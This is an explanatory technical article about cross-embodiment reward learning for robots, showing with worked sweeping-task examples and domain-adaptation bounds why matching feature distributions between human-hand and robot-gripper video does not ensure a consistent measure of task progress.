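# Why matching feature distributions across robot bodies and cameras does not guarantee a consistent measure of task progress

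## What does it mean to read task progress the same way on every body?

In reinforcement learning, a robot improves by trial and error, guided by a reward, which is a number assigned to each situation it reaches. Engineers long wrote the reward formula by hand for each task. Many researchers now learn the reward from video, often of people, because human and internet footage is far more abundant than robot demonstrations, as Zhang, Wu and colleagues note in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey of the field. The learned reward then has to work on a robot whose shape, joints and usually camera differ from those in the video. One popular remedy trains the reward's internal features until their overall statistical distribution is the same for both bodies. Matching the distributions does not ensure that a half-finished task scores as half finished on each body.

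*XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) introduced a sweeping task in a simplified, simulated form. In a physical version, a person pushes three small objects into a marked zone on a table while a camera on her head films her hand. A robot arm with a two-fingered gripper does the same job in view of a fixed camera, and one learned function must score both. The hand can gather all three objects in a single stroke, but the gripper will probably have to move them one at a time.

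Task progress (Y) is the share of the job already done, from 0 to 1. In sweeping, it is the fraction of the objects inside the zone, so Y is 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. In most tasks, progress is harder to count. Zhang and colleagues describe progress in general as a hidden quantity that depends on history, since near-identical pictures can belong to different stages of a long task. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation*, distinguish progress from reward, which guides optimization, from value, which estimates future return, and from elapsed time, which increases even during a pause.

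A domain, D, is the data from one body seen by one camera. The hand is the source domain, which has the demonstrations and perhaps some frames that a person has labelled with their progress. The gripper is the target domain, where the reward must work. An encoder g turns a picture X into a list of numbers Z = g(X), called features, and a predictor h turns the features into an estimate of progress, h(Z). Both domains share h because fitting a second predictor for the gripper would require progress labels that the gripper domain lacks. A predictor that is right on the hand is therefore right on the gripper only if the same Z indicates the same progress on both.

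### How features become a reward

Adversarial imitation derives its reward from a classifier trained to distinguish the expert's states from the learner's. The reward is higher when the classifier finds the learner's states harder to tell from the expert's. *Third-Person Imitation Learning* (Stadie, Abbeel and Sutskever, 2017) uses the reward −log C, where C is the classifier's probability that a state came from the learner. The reward is about 0.01 when C = 0.99 and about 0.69 when C = 0.5. Training alternates between improving the classifier and improving the robot's policy, the rule by which it picks actions. Neither step measures task progress, and the hope is that a robot that resembles the expert will also complete the task.

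That hope fails when the expert's videos show a hand and the learner's show a gripper. The classifier can reach 99% certainty from the metal fingers alone, and the gripper then earns a reward of about 0.01 whether it sweeps perfectly or sits still. Stadie and colleagues foresaw this problem and required the features to carry no information about the domain. They trained a second classifier to predict the domain from the features, and trained the encoder to make that classifier fail.

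The other common construction needs no expert-versus-learner classifier. Zakka and colleagues average the features of the last frames of all the demonstrations to get a goal point z\*, and reward the robot for being near it:

r = −‖Z − z\*‖² / κ

Here κ is a constant that keeps the numbers in a workable range. The reward is dense, meaning it changes during the task instead of arriving only at the end, and it does not depend on how long a body takes. But it relies on distance in feature space shrinking as the task advances, on the new body as well as the old ones.

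### Four properties that are easy to run together

To see what can go wrong, simplify the encoder until it outputs a single number z, with larger values intended for more progress. Suppose there are 100 frames from each domain, spread over the levels of progress like this:

| Objects in the zone | Progress Y | Hand frames | Gripper frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 20 | 20 |
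| 2 | 2/3 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 1 | 40 | 20 |

The hand finishes quickly and the recording continues afterward, while the gripper spends a long time grasping the first object. This kind of difference in how often each level of progress occurs is called label shift. It is hard to avoid when bodies work differently. In the simulated task, a gripper's demonstrations last on average 2.3 times as long as a long stick's, because the stick can push everything at once but the gripper often has to handle the pieces one at a time.

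"Reading progress the same way" could mean any of four things:

- Equal feature distributions: P(Z | hand) = P(Z | gripper), so that Z is independent of D. Marginal matching aims at this.
- Equal features given progress: P(Z | Y, hand) = P(Z | Y, gripper), so that Z is independent of D once Y is fixed. Two-object frames, for example, get the same spread of features on both bodies.
- Equal progress given features: P(Y | Z, hand) = P(Y | Z, gripper), so that Y is independent of D once Z is fixed. A given feature value stands for the same progress on both bodies.
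- Correct order on each body: whenever one hand state is further along than another, its z is larger, and likewise among gripper states. This involves no comparison between the bodies at all.

The ideal encoder counts the objects in the zone. The same progress gives the same features on both bodies, the same features indicate the same progress, and frames from each body are ordered correctly by progress. Its feature distributions still differ between the bodies, because z = 3 on 40% of the hand frames and only 20% of the gripper frames. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) makes the general point that when the shares of the labels differ between domains, a perfect classifier's outputs cannot have the same distribution in both. A training objective that penalizes unequal feature distributions therefore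 penalizes the best encoder.

An encoder would be useless if it output the number of objects in the zone for the hand and three minus that number for the gripper.

| Feature z | Hand frames | Objects in zone (hand) | Gripper frames | Objects in zone (gripper) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 3 |
| 1 | 20 | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| 2 | 20 | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| 3 | 40 | 3 | 40 | 0 |

The feature distributions agree exactly, so a classifier that sees only z can identify the domain no better than chance. But empty-zone frames get z = 0 on the hand and z = 3 on the gripper, z = 3 means "finished" on one body and "not started" on the other, and z orders the gripper's states backwards. The table therefore shows that equal feature distributions imply none of the other three properties.

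If the goal is z\* = 3, where the hand's demonstrations end, and κ = 9, the hand's reward climbs from −1 at the start to 0 at the finish. The gripper's reward starts at 0, the maximum, and drops to −0.11 with one object in the zone, −0.44 with two and −1 when the job is complete. A gripper robot trained on this reward would learn to leave the objects alone, and to push one back out if it had already rolled into the zone. This fault is called conditional shift, in which the same features stand for different progress in the two domains, or the same progress produces different features.

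A less absurd encoder does quieter damage. An encoder can pick up details other than the count, such as how close the gripper is to the first object, or whether the hand has withdrawn after finishing. Suppose it uses them to spread the frames over five values:

| Feature z | Hand frames | Objects in zone (hand) | Gripper frames | Objects in zone (gripper) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
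| 1 | 20 | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| 3 | 20 | 3 | 20 | 2 |
| 4 | 20 | 3 | 20 | 3 |

The distributions match again, and this time the features rank progress correctly on both bodies. But an engineer using the hand data would set the success threshold at z ≥ 3, which is right on all 100 hand frames. On the gripper, that rule fires on 40 frames, and in 20 of them an object is still outside the zone. The robot then stops early or receives its success reward with the task two-thirds done. The original data differed between bodies in how often each progress level occurs, and by matching the feature distributions, the encoder made the same feature value stand for different levels of progress on the two bodies.

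How much this matters depends on what the score is for. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, point out that choosing among candidate executions requires only their order, so the stretched scale would be good enough for ranking one gripper attempt against another. A threshold, however, depends on the actual values. A common test of reward models checks only order, by measuring whether later frames of a successful demonstration score higher. Liang and colleagues observe that any score that rises with time also passes this test. Zhang and colleagues likewise treat ordering and calibration (agreement with actual completion percentages) as separate properties that need separate tests. The five-value encoder would pass the ordering test on each body but fail the calibration test on at least one.

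There are signs of the scale problem in practice. According to *Yuheng* (2026), which proposes its own progress model, distances in feature space often lack a calibrated 0-to-1 meaning and degrade when the viewpoint or the robot's form changes. *RoboReward* (2026) compares 22 vision-language models on grading robot attempts from 1 to 5. The best had an average error of 0.665 overall but 1.394 on recordings of one two-armed robot. Those recordings may also differ from the rest in task, scene and camera, so it is unknown how much of the gap is due to the robot's body.

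The easiest way to match two feature distributions is to discard all information about the input. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) describes an encoder that outputs the same constant for every picture, which makes its feature distributions identical whatever the domains look like. Its features are also trivially equal given progress, so that property is not worth much either unless the features still vary with progress. Equal progress given features does not hold here, because the single feature value means "finished" 40% of the time on the hand and 20% on the gripper. Without label shift, it would hold too. The encoder no longer orders states by progress and is useless as a reward, because every state lies at the same distance from the goal and trial and error has no increase in reward to follow. A partial version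 is probably the more realistic worry. An encoder might still separate the start from the finish but give one object and two objects the same value, leaving the reward flat in the middle of the task, where the gripper most needs guidance.

Equal progress given features can also hold vacuously. If the encoder outputs the count for the hand and the count plus ten for the gripper, no value of z occurs in both domains, so the condition has nothing to compare. The features also order progress correctly on each body. Yet a predictor fitted to the hand has no training data for features above 3, and a reward based on distance to the goal z\* = 3 favors the gripper's starting state (z = 10) over its finished state (z = 13), because the starting state is closer.

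### Names in the literature

Papers use different terms for these conditions. *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013) distinguishes target shift, in which only the shares of the labels change, from conditional shift, in which the inputs belonging to each label change, and treats the two together as a third case. Label shift, as Tachet des Combes and colleagues strictly define it, is the same as target shift, so the inputs for a given label must look alike in both domains. A hand and a gripper can't meet that requirement because their pictures never look alike. Tachet des Combes and colleagues therefore require the features to match instead of the pictures and call this "generalized label shift", which here means equal features given progress. *Domain Invariant Representation Learning with Domain Density Transformations* (2021) uses "conditional distribution alignment"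 for equal progress given features. Two methods described as conditional matching can therefore match different things.

In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, Behnam and Wang (2026) argue that the right condition to enforce depends on what causes what. When the label causes the observation, as a disease causes symptoms, the features should be equal given the label. Other causal structures call for equal labels given the features, or for equal feature distributions, and enforcing the wrong condition can discard information that prediction needs. Sweeping seems closest to the disease case, because the objects' positions, together with the body and the camera, determine the picture. If so, the gripper needs features that are equal given progress and still change as each object goes in.

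## Why was matching feature distributions expected to work?

Checking whether features match at each level of progress requires progress labels for both bodies, and the gripper has none. Matching the overall distributions requires only unlabelled frames, which are easy to collect. A theorem also supported the approach by bounding the error that a predictor trained on one domain can make on another.

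### The bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the bound for yes-or-no predictions. For sweeping, let the prediction be whether all three objects are in the zone, and let a predictor's error be the share of frames it gets wrong. Then for every predictor h in the class H that the engineer is willing to consider:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

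The left side is the error on the target domain (the gripper), which nobody can measure without gripper labels. The first term on the right, ε_S(h), is the error on the hand, which has labels.

The second term depends on the divergence, d. Any two predictors in H disagree on some fraction of hand frames and some fraction of gripper frames, and d is twice the largest gap between those fractions for any pair. Disagreement between predictors doesn't depend on the right answer, so d can be estimated without labels. In practice, engineers approximate it by training a classifier to tell hand frames from gripper frames. If the classifier errs on a fraction e of new frames, the estimate is 2(1 − 2e), which is 1.96 when the classifier is wrong 1% of the time and 0 when it does no better than guessing.

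The third term, λ, is the joint error: the lowest total any single predictor in H can reach when its error on the hand and its error on the gripper are added together.

To prove the bound, let h\* be the predictor that reaches λ. On the gripper, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree on the gripper at most ½ d more often than on the hand. On the hand, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound. With a limited number of frames, the theorem has another term that shrinks as the sample grows. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, note that similar results exist for continuous labels, which would cover progress as a fraction from 0 to 1.

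Ben-David and colleagues recognized that if λ is large, no predictor does well on both domains, so training on the source alone cannot find one. But computing λ requires target labels, so researchers had to make an assumption about it. In the first version of the theory, *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006), Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues stated the bound for a fixed encoder and assumed that λ is small for any reasonable encoder. They knew that one can construct cases where this assumption fails, but believed that such cases do not occur in realistic problems, because the rule linking inputs to labels is usually about equally simple in both domains. With λ assumed small, the remaining terms to reduce were the source error and the divergence.

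Their experiment fitted the theory. They trained a program to mark parts of speech in *Wall Street Journal* text and tested it on biomedical abstracts, using three sets of features:

| Features | Training loss on news text | Estimated divergence (maximum 2) | Error on biomedical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original word features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random projections | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
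| Structural correspondence learning | 0.07 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

Structural correspondence learning links words across the two kinds of text through other words that are common in both. It gave a low loss on the source (news) text, a low divergence, and the lowest target error. Random projections lowered the divergence almost as much but discarded information the tagger needed, so the loss on the news text was higher. None of the three encoders was trained to reduce the divergence directly.

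### Gradient reversal

Neural networks made it practical to learn the encoder and the predictor together. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, built a training procedure from three networks: the encoder, the predictor and a domain classifier that guesses from the features which domain a frame came from. For the hand and the gripper, one round would go like this:

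1. Draw a batch of frames, half from the hand with labels and half from the gripper without.
2. Encode every frame. Compute the predictor's loss on the hand frames and the domain classifier's loss on all of them.
3. Adjust the predictor to lower its loss and the domain classifier to lower its own.
4. Adjust the encoder to lower the predictor's loss and to raise the domain classifier's loss.

Training software adjusts the networks' weights using gradients, which it passes backward through the networks. A gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the loss fastest, so the software normally moves the weights the opposite way. Ganin and Lempitsky placed an extra layer between the encoder and the domain classifier and otherwise used ordinary training. The layer leaves the features unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −w on the backward pass.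 Suppose the domain classifier relies on a feature that responds to metal fingers. Its own update strengthens its use of that feature, while the reversed gradient pushes the encoder to weaken the feature.

The weight w sets how much matching counts relative to prediction. Early in training the domain classifier's signal is noisy, so Ganin and Lempitsky raised w gradually from 0 to 1, reaching about 0.99 halfway through training.

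The method did well on images. With labelled handwritten digits as the source and the same digits blended into color photographs as the target, accuracy on the target rose from 57.5% to 81.5%. A network trained with target labels reached 98.9%. Accuracy rose from 74.0% to 88.7% when the source was synthetic traffic signs and the target was real ones. The method brought no improvement when the source was plain handwritten digits and the target was photographed house numbers.

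Ganin and Lempitsky also suggested choosing settings such as w without target labels by looking for a low source error together with a high domain-classifier error. They observed that adaptation generally succeeded when both held. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) made the link to the theorem explicit in a fuller account, *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*. They wrote that the target error can be low only if the joint error is low, and then designed the training to trade off the other two terms.

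### Matching without a domain classifier

In *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation*, Wilson and Cook (2018) describe a common layout for these methods in which the component that aligns the domains can vary. Two alternatives to the domain classifier use a formula to measure the gap between the feature distributions.

Maximum mean discrepancy starts from a kernel, k, a function that scores how similar two feature vectors are. A Gaussian kernel gives 1 for identical vectors and falls toward 0 as they move apart. One averages the scores over pairs of hand frames, pairs of gripper frames and mixed pairs:

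MMD² = mean k(hand, hand) + mean k(gripper, gripper) − 2 × mean k(hand, gripper)

With a Gaussian kernel and unlimited data, the discrepancy is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and the encoder can be trained to lower it directly. But a smaller discrepancy does not always mean an easier transfer. Johansson and colleagues constructed two problems. In the first, the source data cover the whole target, and in the second, a significant part of the target lies outside the source. The discrepancy was smaller in the second problem, although only the first gives a learner enough information to predict the target labels.

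Optimal transport measures how far one set of features would have to move to become the other. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible average movement per frame. For the encoder that counts the objects in the zone, the gripper frames are spread 40, 20, 20, 20 over the values 0 to 3, and the hand frames are spread 20, 20, 20, 40. The first spread becomes the second if 20 frames move three steps each, or if 60 frames move one step each. Both plans average 0.6 steps per frame, the minimum, and both pair some gripper frames with hand frames that show a different number of objects in the zone. The distance depends only on where the features lie, so it includes no penalty for pairing frames with unequal progress.

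### From image labels to imitation rewards

Stadie and colleagues applied gradient reversal to imitation rewards. They formulated the problem with a strict constraint that the features and the domain have zero mutual information, meaning that knowing one does not reduce uncertainty about the other.

The implemented algorithm replaces the constraint with a weighted penalty. Training updates the encoder to lower the loss of the expert classifier, which separates expert from non-expert behavior, and to raise the domain classifier's loss through a reversed gradient of weight w. The features may therefore keep some information about the domain if that lowers the expert classifier's loss enough, and may lose some information about the task if that raises the domain classifier's loss enough.

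The expert classifier receives features from two frames, one at time t and one four steps later, because two frames show which way an object is moving. A single frame of an object far from its target cannot show whether the policy is bad or the starting position was unlucky. The domain classifier receives only the first frame.

Stadie and colleagues also collected failed demonstrations in the expert's domain, to give the expert classifier enough to learn from. Without them, every frame from the expert's domain would show good behavior and every frame from the learner's domain would come from a novice, so both classifiers would divide the frames in the same way. The encoder would then have to preserve and remove the same information. With failures included, the expert classifier can learn what separates good attempts from bad ones within one domain. However, the failures only provide a coarse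 label of success or failure in the expert's domain, and they don't indicate which learner states show a half-finished task.

The tests used three tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with images 50 pixels square:

| Task | What the learner must do | What differs from the expert's version |
|---|---|---|
| Point mass | Move a point to a target in a plane | Camera angle, target color |
| Reacher | Bring a two-jointed arm to a target | Camera angle, arm length, target color |
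| Inverted pendulum | Balance a pole | Pole color |

The cameras in the first two tasks differed by about 40 degrees. The only change in body was the length of the reacher's arm, so these experiments tested a change of viewpoint much more than a change of body.

For modest changes of view, matching worked as its designers had hoped. Training was unstable at first but produced reasonable policies on all three tasks. The domain classifier was essential to strong performance on each task, while the second frame helped only marginally. Imitation from demonstrations in the learner's own view, an easier problem, did better as expected, but the third-person method was competitive. A policy trained on first-person data and moved to the third-person setting failed badly.

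As the difference in camera angle grew, the point mass's final reward changed roughly linearly, while the reacher's varied more erratically. If the encoder had removed the camera's influence without harming task performance, both rewards should have stayed roughly constant. On the pendulum, any change in camera angle made the method fail. Stadie and colleagues attributed this to the lack of a target point in the scene, which left the domain-invariant features with too little information. Performance also depended on the weight w. When w was too low, learning was slower and the domain could still be identified from the features, and when it was too high, training destroyed information so quickly that no accurate reward could be recovered.

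These results all measure how well the trained policies and the domain classifier performed. Stadie and colleagues did not compare the learned reward with how much of the task was complete, and on tasks this simple, a policy could probably succeed with a reward that tracks progress only roughly.

### The joint error depends on the encoder

Papers that build on the bound often treat λ as a constant. Ganin and Lempitsky wrote it as C and noted that it does not depend on the particular predictor. *Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023) describes it the same way, and *UDALM* (2021) reports that researchers consider the term relatively small and ignore it in practice. λ does not depend on h because it is defined by the best predictor available, but it does depend on the encoder, because every predictor takes the encoder's features as input.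 The 2006 theorem held the encoder fixed, whereas gradient reversal changes it at every step.

Johansson and colleagues proved that encoding pictures as features cannot increase the largest gap in disagreement or decrease the lowest joint error. *Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) states the result as "invariance hurts adaptability". Any predictor that works from features is also a predictor that works from pictures, because one can encode the picture first. The reverse does not hold, because the features lose some distinctions between pictures. Encoding therefore leaves fewer predictors to choose from when finding the largest gap or the lowest error.

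The three sweeping encoders from the previous section show the size of the effect. For each one, suppose the predictor recognizes a finished task perfectly on the hand and H includes every possible rule on z.

| Encoder | Hand error | ½ d | λ | Bound on gripper error | Actual gripper error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the objects | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Spreads frames over five values | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
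| Reverses the gripper's count | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The reversed encoder maps 40 finished hand frames and 40 gripper frames with an empty zone to z = 3, so any rule based on z gets one of these groups wrong, which adds 0.4 to the joint error. The frames at z = 0 add another 0.2 in the same way. The bound holds in every row. But training uses only the hand error and the divergence, and the counting encoder scores worst of the three on those two numbers.

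Another common justification has the same gap. Ganin and Lempitsky reasoned that matched features would give equal accuracy on both domains under covariate shift, the assumption that a given input has the same label probabilities in each domain. The assumption is reasonable for pictures of the sweeping task, since three objects in the zone mean the task is finished whichever robot body is in view. But Johansson and colleagues point out that it can hold for the pictures and fail for the features, and that in general only an invertible encoder, which loses no information, is sure to preserve it. An encoder that hides the body from the features must lose information, so it lacks this guarantee.

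Researchers with access to target labels have since measured the joint error. *Interventional Domain Adaptation* (2020) trained a new classifier on the adapted features and true labels of both domains, and found that domain-adversarial training had increased the joint error on image-recognition tasks. *Towards Category and Domain Alignment* (2021) made a similar measurement and found a much lower joint error after adding a component for category information to the same kind of training. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferability vs. Discriminability*, traced the damage to the structure of the features, where adversarial training favored a few dominant directions in feature space and suppressed others that help distinguish the classes.

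An engineer with no gripper labels cannot run these checks. Under Ganin and Lempitsky's rule for choosing settings, the five-value encoder and the reversed one would both look like complete successes, because each makes no error on the hand and the domain classifier does no better than chance.

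## How much error does matching force when progress is distributed differently?

The five-value encoder led to mistakes on 20% of the gripper frames. No other encoder with matched features could have done better without adding mistakes on the hand. When finished frames make up a larger share of one body's data than of the other's, exact matching forces the error rates on the two bodies to add up to at least the difference between those shares.

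Suppose the task is finished in 50% of the hand frames and 10% of the gripper frames. If the features have exactly the same distribution on both bodies, a shared predictor outputs "finished" on the same share of frames for each. Call that share q. At least |0.5 − q| of the hand frames then get the wrong output, since the predictor flags that many too many or too few. On the gripper, the output is wrong for at least |0.1 − q| of the frames. So, whatever q is:

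ε_S + ε_T ≥ |0.5 − q| + |0.1 − q| ≥ 0.4

The choice of q only determines how the errors divide between the bodies. At q = 0.3, each body could have an error of 0.2. But an engineer who has labels only for the hand will fit the predictor to the hand, which puts q at 0.5 and all of the error on the gripper. The predictor then labels half of the gripper frames as finished, and at most a fifth of those really are.

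*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) presents this bound for fairness problems, where the two domains are groups of people and the predictor must approve both groups at the same rate. The proof doesn't depend on how the encoder works, so the bound still holds when each body has its own encoder, as long as the features match and the predictor is shared. Zhao and colleagues noted the same about their related bound.

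In practice, training matches features only approximately. Zhao and Gordon cover this case with the total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any one event under two distributions. The errors must sum to at least the gap in finished shares minus the total variation distance between the features. If that distance is 0.1 in the example above, the minimum total error drops from 0.4 to 0.3. The encoder that counts objects in the zone has a distance of 0.2, equal to its gap in finished shares, so its minimum is zero.

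Zhao and Gordon tested the tradeoff on US census data, predicting whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year while an adversary tried to recover the person's sex from the features. In the data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned that much, a gap of 0.197. The last column below shows this gap minus the gap in predictions.

| Weight on the adversary | Gap in share predicted to be high earners | Sum of the two error rates | Minimum sum |
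|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.189 | 0.275 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.113 | 0.286 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.295 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.360 | 0.169 |

The errors rose with the weight, as the theory predicts, but not by the same amount as the minimum set by the bound. Income is hard to predict from census answers, so the classifier was already making more errors than the minimum, and closing most of the gap added only 0.02 to the errors. The final increase in weight added 0.065 and barely changed the gap. The bound doesn't explain that last rise in errors, and the adversary may have been destroying useful information by then.

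Requiring equal features given progress, as well as equal feature distributions, makes the problem worse. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that when the shares of a yes-or-no outcome differ between groups, features that meet both conditions carry no information about the outcome. In the original sweeping data, for example, the hand has 20 more finished frames than the gripper and 20 fewer empty-zone frames, and the other levels are equally common. If each level has the same features on both bodies, the overall distributions can match only if finished frames have the same features as empty-zone frames, which would make the goal of the task indistinguishable from its start.

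### The 2019 theorem

Zhao and colleagues proved their bound for domain adaptation with a different measure, the Jensen-Shannon distance d, which is the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If a fair coin toss picks one of two bodies and a frame is drawn from that body's data, the divergence is the number of bits that the frame's feature value gives about the toss. It is 0 when the two bodies' feature distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. The distance d obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between two distributions is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third.

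Write Y for true labels, Ŷ for predictions and Z for features, with subscripts for the source and the target. The proof has four steps:

1. The predictor computes Ŷ from Z, and computation cannot add information about the body. So d(Ŷ_S, Ŷ_T) ≤ d(Z_S, Z_T).
2. By the triangle inequality, going from the source labels to the target labels by way of the predictions is no shorter than going directly: d(Y_S, Y_T) ≤ d(Y_S, Ŷ_S) + d(Ŷ_S, Ŷ_T) + d(Ŷ_T, Y_T).
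3. Within one domain, a result known as Lin's lemma bounds the divergence between labels and predictions by the difference in their shares of "finished", which cannot exceed the error rate. So d(Y_S, Ŷ_S) ≤ √ε_S, and likewise for the target.
4. Combining these gives √ε_S + √ε_T ≥ d(Y_S, Y_T) − d(Z_S, Z_T). The square of a sum of two numbers is at most twice the sum of their squares, so if the right side is not negative:

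ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ [d(Y_S, Y_T) − d(Z_S, Z_T)]²

For finished shares of 50% and 10%, the divergence between the labels is about 0.147. If the features match perfectly, the summed error is at least 0.07 by the theorem, compared with 0.4 by counting.

Two of the steps remove most of the 0.4 difference in shares. Lin's lemma replaces it with a divergence, which is usually much smaller and here is 0.147. Step 4 then halves the result, which is only necessary if the two errors are equal. If the predictor is perfect on the hand, the halving is unnecessary and the gripper error is at least 0.147. When all of one body's frames are finished and all of the other's are unfinished, the theorem gives a minimum of 0.5, although the true minimum is 1. Zhao and Gordon confirm that the total variation version gives the higher minimum when features match exactly.

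The Jensen-Shannon version is still useful because standard adversarial training lowers this divergence between the features, so the bound applies directly to that training. Tachet des Combes and colleagues extended the bound to any number of classes, which covers the four levels of progress in sweeping, and showed that it also holds when the adversary receives the predictions as input along with the features.

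### Partial progress

A yes-or-no label is the same for a frame with two objects in the zone as for a frame with none. When progress is measured from 0 to 1, the natural measure of error is the mean absolute error, the average distance between predicted and true progress. The corresponding bound uses the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average movement that turns one distribution into the other.

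On the hand, moving each frame's true progress to its predicted progress is one way to turn the distribution of true progress into the distribution of predictions. The average movement is the mean absolute error, so the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions can't be larger. The same holds on the gripper. If the features match, both bodies have the same distribution of predictions, and the triangle inequality gives

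MAE_S + MAE_T ≥ W₁(Y_S, Y_T)

*Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (Zhao, 2021) proves this for predictions that must have the same distribution in two groups, and gives versions for other measures of error. It follows that the two errors sum to at least the difference in average progress. In sweeping, average progress is 0.6 on the hand frames and 0.4 on the gripper frames, so the errors sum to at least 0.2.

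Zhao also covers approximate matching, which lowers the minimum error by the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of predictions. If the predictor changes steeply with z, that distance can be large even when the feature distributions are close. An engineer who sees a small Wasserstein distance between features therefore needs to know how steep the predictor is before drawing conclusions about progress.

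In a case where progress varies continuously, the hand frames are spread evenly over progress from 0 to 1, and the gripper frames over progress from 0 to 0.4, because the robot has not yet learned to get further. Average progress is 0.5 for the hand and 0.2 for the gripper, so the errors must sum to at least 0.3. One encoder that matches the features outputs true progress for the hand and 2.5 times true progress for the gripper. Both bodies' features are then spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a larger z always means more progress on the same body. A predictor that is exact on the hand overstates the gripper's progress by 1.5 times its true value, or 0.3 on average, which is the minimum.

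The same construction works for any two distributions of progress. The encoder gives a gripper frame at the 70th percentile of gripper progress the same value as a hand frame at the 70th percentile of hand progress. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2020) uses similar percentile maps to convert predictions for one group into the scale of another. *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning* (2020) uses the squared Wasserstein distance to express the squared error that matching forces, and the predictor that minimizes this error is a compromise between the groups. In the example, a predictor that outputs 0.7z has a mean squared error of 0.03 on each body, but finding it requires gripper labels. A predictor fitted to the hand alone has no error on the hand and 0.12 on the gripper, twice the compromise's total of 0.06.

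### Is the right order enough?

A robot learning by trial and error might seem not to need the scale, because a score that always rises with progress should still lead it in the right direction. The encoder that multiplies by 2.5 produces such a score.

Thresholds still fail, as they did with the five-value encoder. The gripper reaches a success threshold of 0.9, set on the hand, at a true progress of 0.36. The robot would stop, or receive its success bonus, with nearly two-thirds of the task left.

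Rewards based on distance to a goal have a related problem. The hand demonstrations end at z\* = 1, and the gripper reaches z = 1 at progress 0.4. If the encoder keeps multiplying progress by 2.5 beyond its training data, progress of 0.8 gives z = 2, which is as far from the goal as the starting state. The reward peaks at progress 0.4 and then falls, so the robot learns to stop at 0.4. If the encoder outputs 1 for every later state, the reward is flat after 0.4 and the robot has no reason to continue. The encoder ordered all the gripper data correctly, but that data didn't include the part of the task the robot still had to learn.

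A predictor can also lose order that the features preserve. The five-value encoder ranks gripper frames correctly, with z = 3 for two objects in the zone and z = 4 for three. For the hand, both values correspond to a finished task, so a predictor fitted to the hand outputs 1 for both. When the robot sweeps in the last object, its predicted progress therefore does not increase.

The scale also affects how a robot weighs risk, even if the encoder orders states perfectly. Suppose an encoder scores an untouched task at 0, a half-finished one at 0.8 and a finished one at 1. A robot maximizing its average score would prefer a plan that always gets halfway (0.8) to one that finishes 70% of the time and otherwise achieves nothing (0.7). The second plan makes more actual progress on average, 0.7 against 0.5.

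Matching also doesn't guarantee that features rank frames by progress. Another encoder could count objects correctly on the hand and on most gripper frames, but assign 20 of the 40 empty-zone gripper frames to z = 3. Its feature distributions would match exactly, and its mean absolute error would be 0.2, the same as the five-value encoder's and equal to the minimum. Yet half of the frames in which the gripper has done nothing would earn the maximum reward. The five-value encoder has a lower squared error, but calculating that requires gripper labels.

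### Does the problem disappear as the robot improves?

In imitation learning, the target frames come from the robot's own attempts, so their distribution changes during training. A robot that comes to behave like the expert should spend its time at similar levels of progress, and the minimum error should shrink toward zero. The continuous example shows how this would go if the robot's frames always spread evenly from 0 to its best progress so far, and the encoder preserved their order:

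| Robot's best progress so far | Minimum summed error | True progress at which a 0.9 threshold is reached |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.90 |

The distortion is worst at the beginning, when the robot most needs guidance. A robot whose best attempt completes a tenth of the task already gets the expert's top score for it. The error shrinks only if the robot improves, and it has to improve using the distorted reward. Exploration or an encoder that generalizes well might help it improve despite this. Incomplete matching might also help, since the bound on the error weakens as the features differ more. In the third-person imitation experiments, the expert's domain also included failed demonstrations, which probably made its mix of progress more like an untrained robot's.

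Even after full training, a robot's distribution of progress can still differ from another robot's. In the original sweeping data, both bodies finish the task, yet 40% of the gripper frames show an empty zone. If the gripper always finished but worked at a different pace from the other body, matching would still force an error of at least 0.2.

### The digit experiments

Zhao and colleagues tested for the predicted loss of accuracy in image recognition. They used handwritten digits from MNIST and USPS and photographed house numbers from SVHN. For each of four transfers between these datasets, they trained a network with gradient reversal and measured its accuracy on the target throughout training. Target accuracy rose within the first ten iterations, then slowly declined while accuracy on the source training data kept improving.

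The shares of the ten digits differ only slightly between these collections, so the bound forces little error and other causes could explain the decline. The follow-up tests are stronger evidence. Zhao and colleagues removed 70% of the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST, kept all of USPS as the target, and saw a larger decline.

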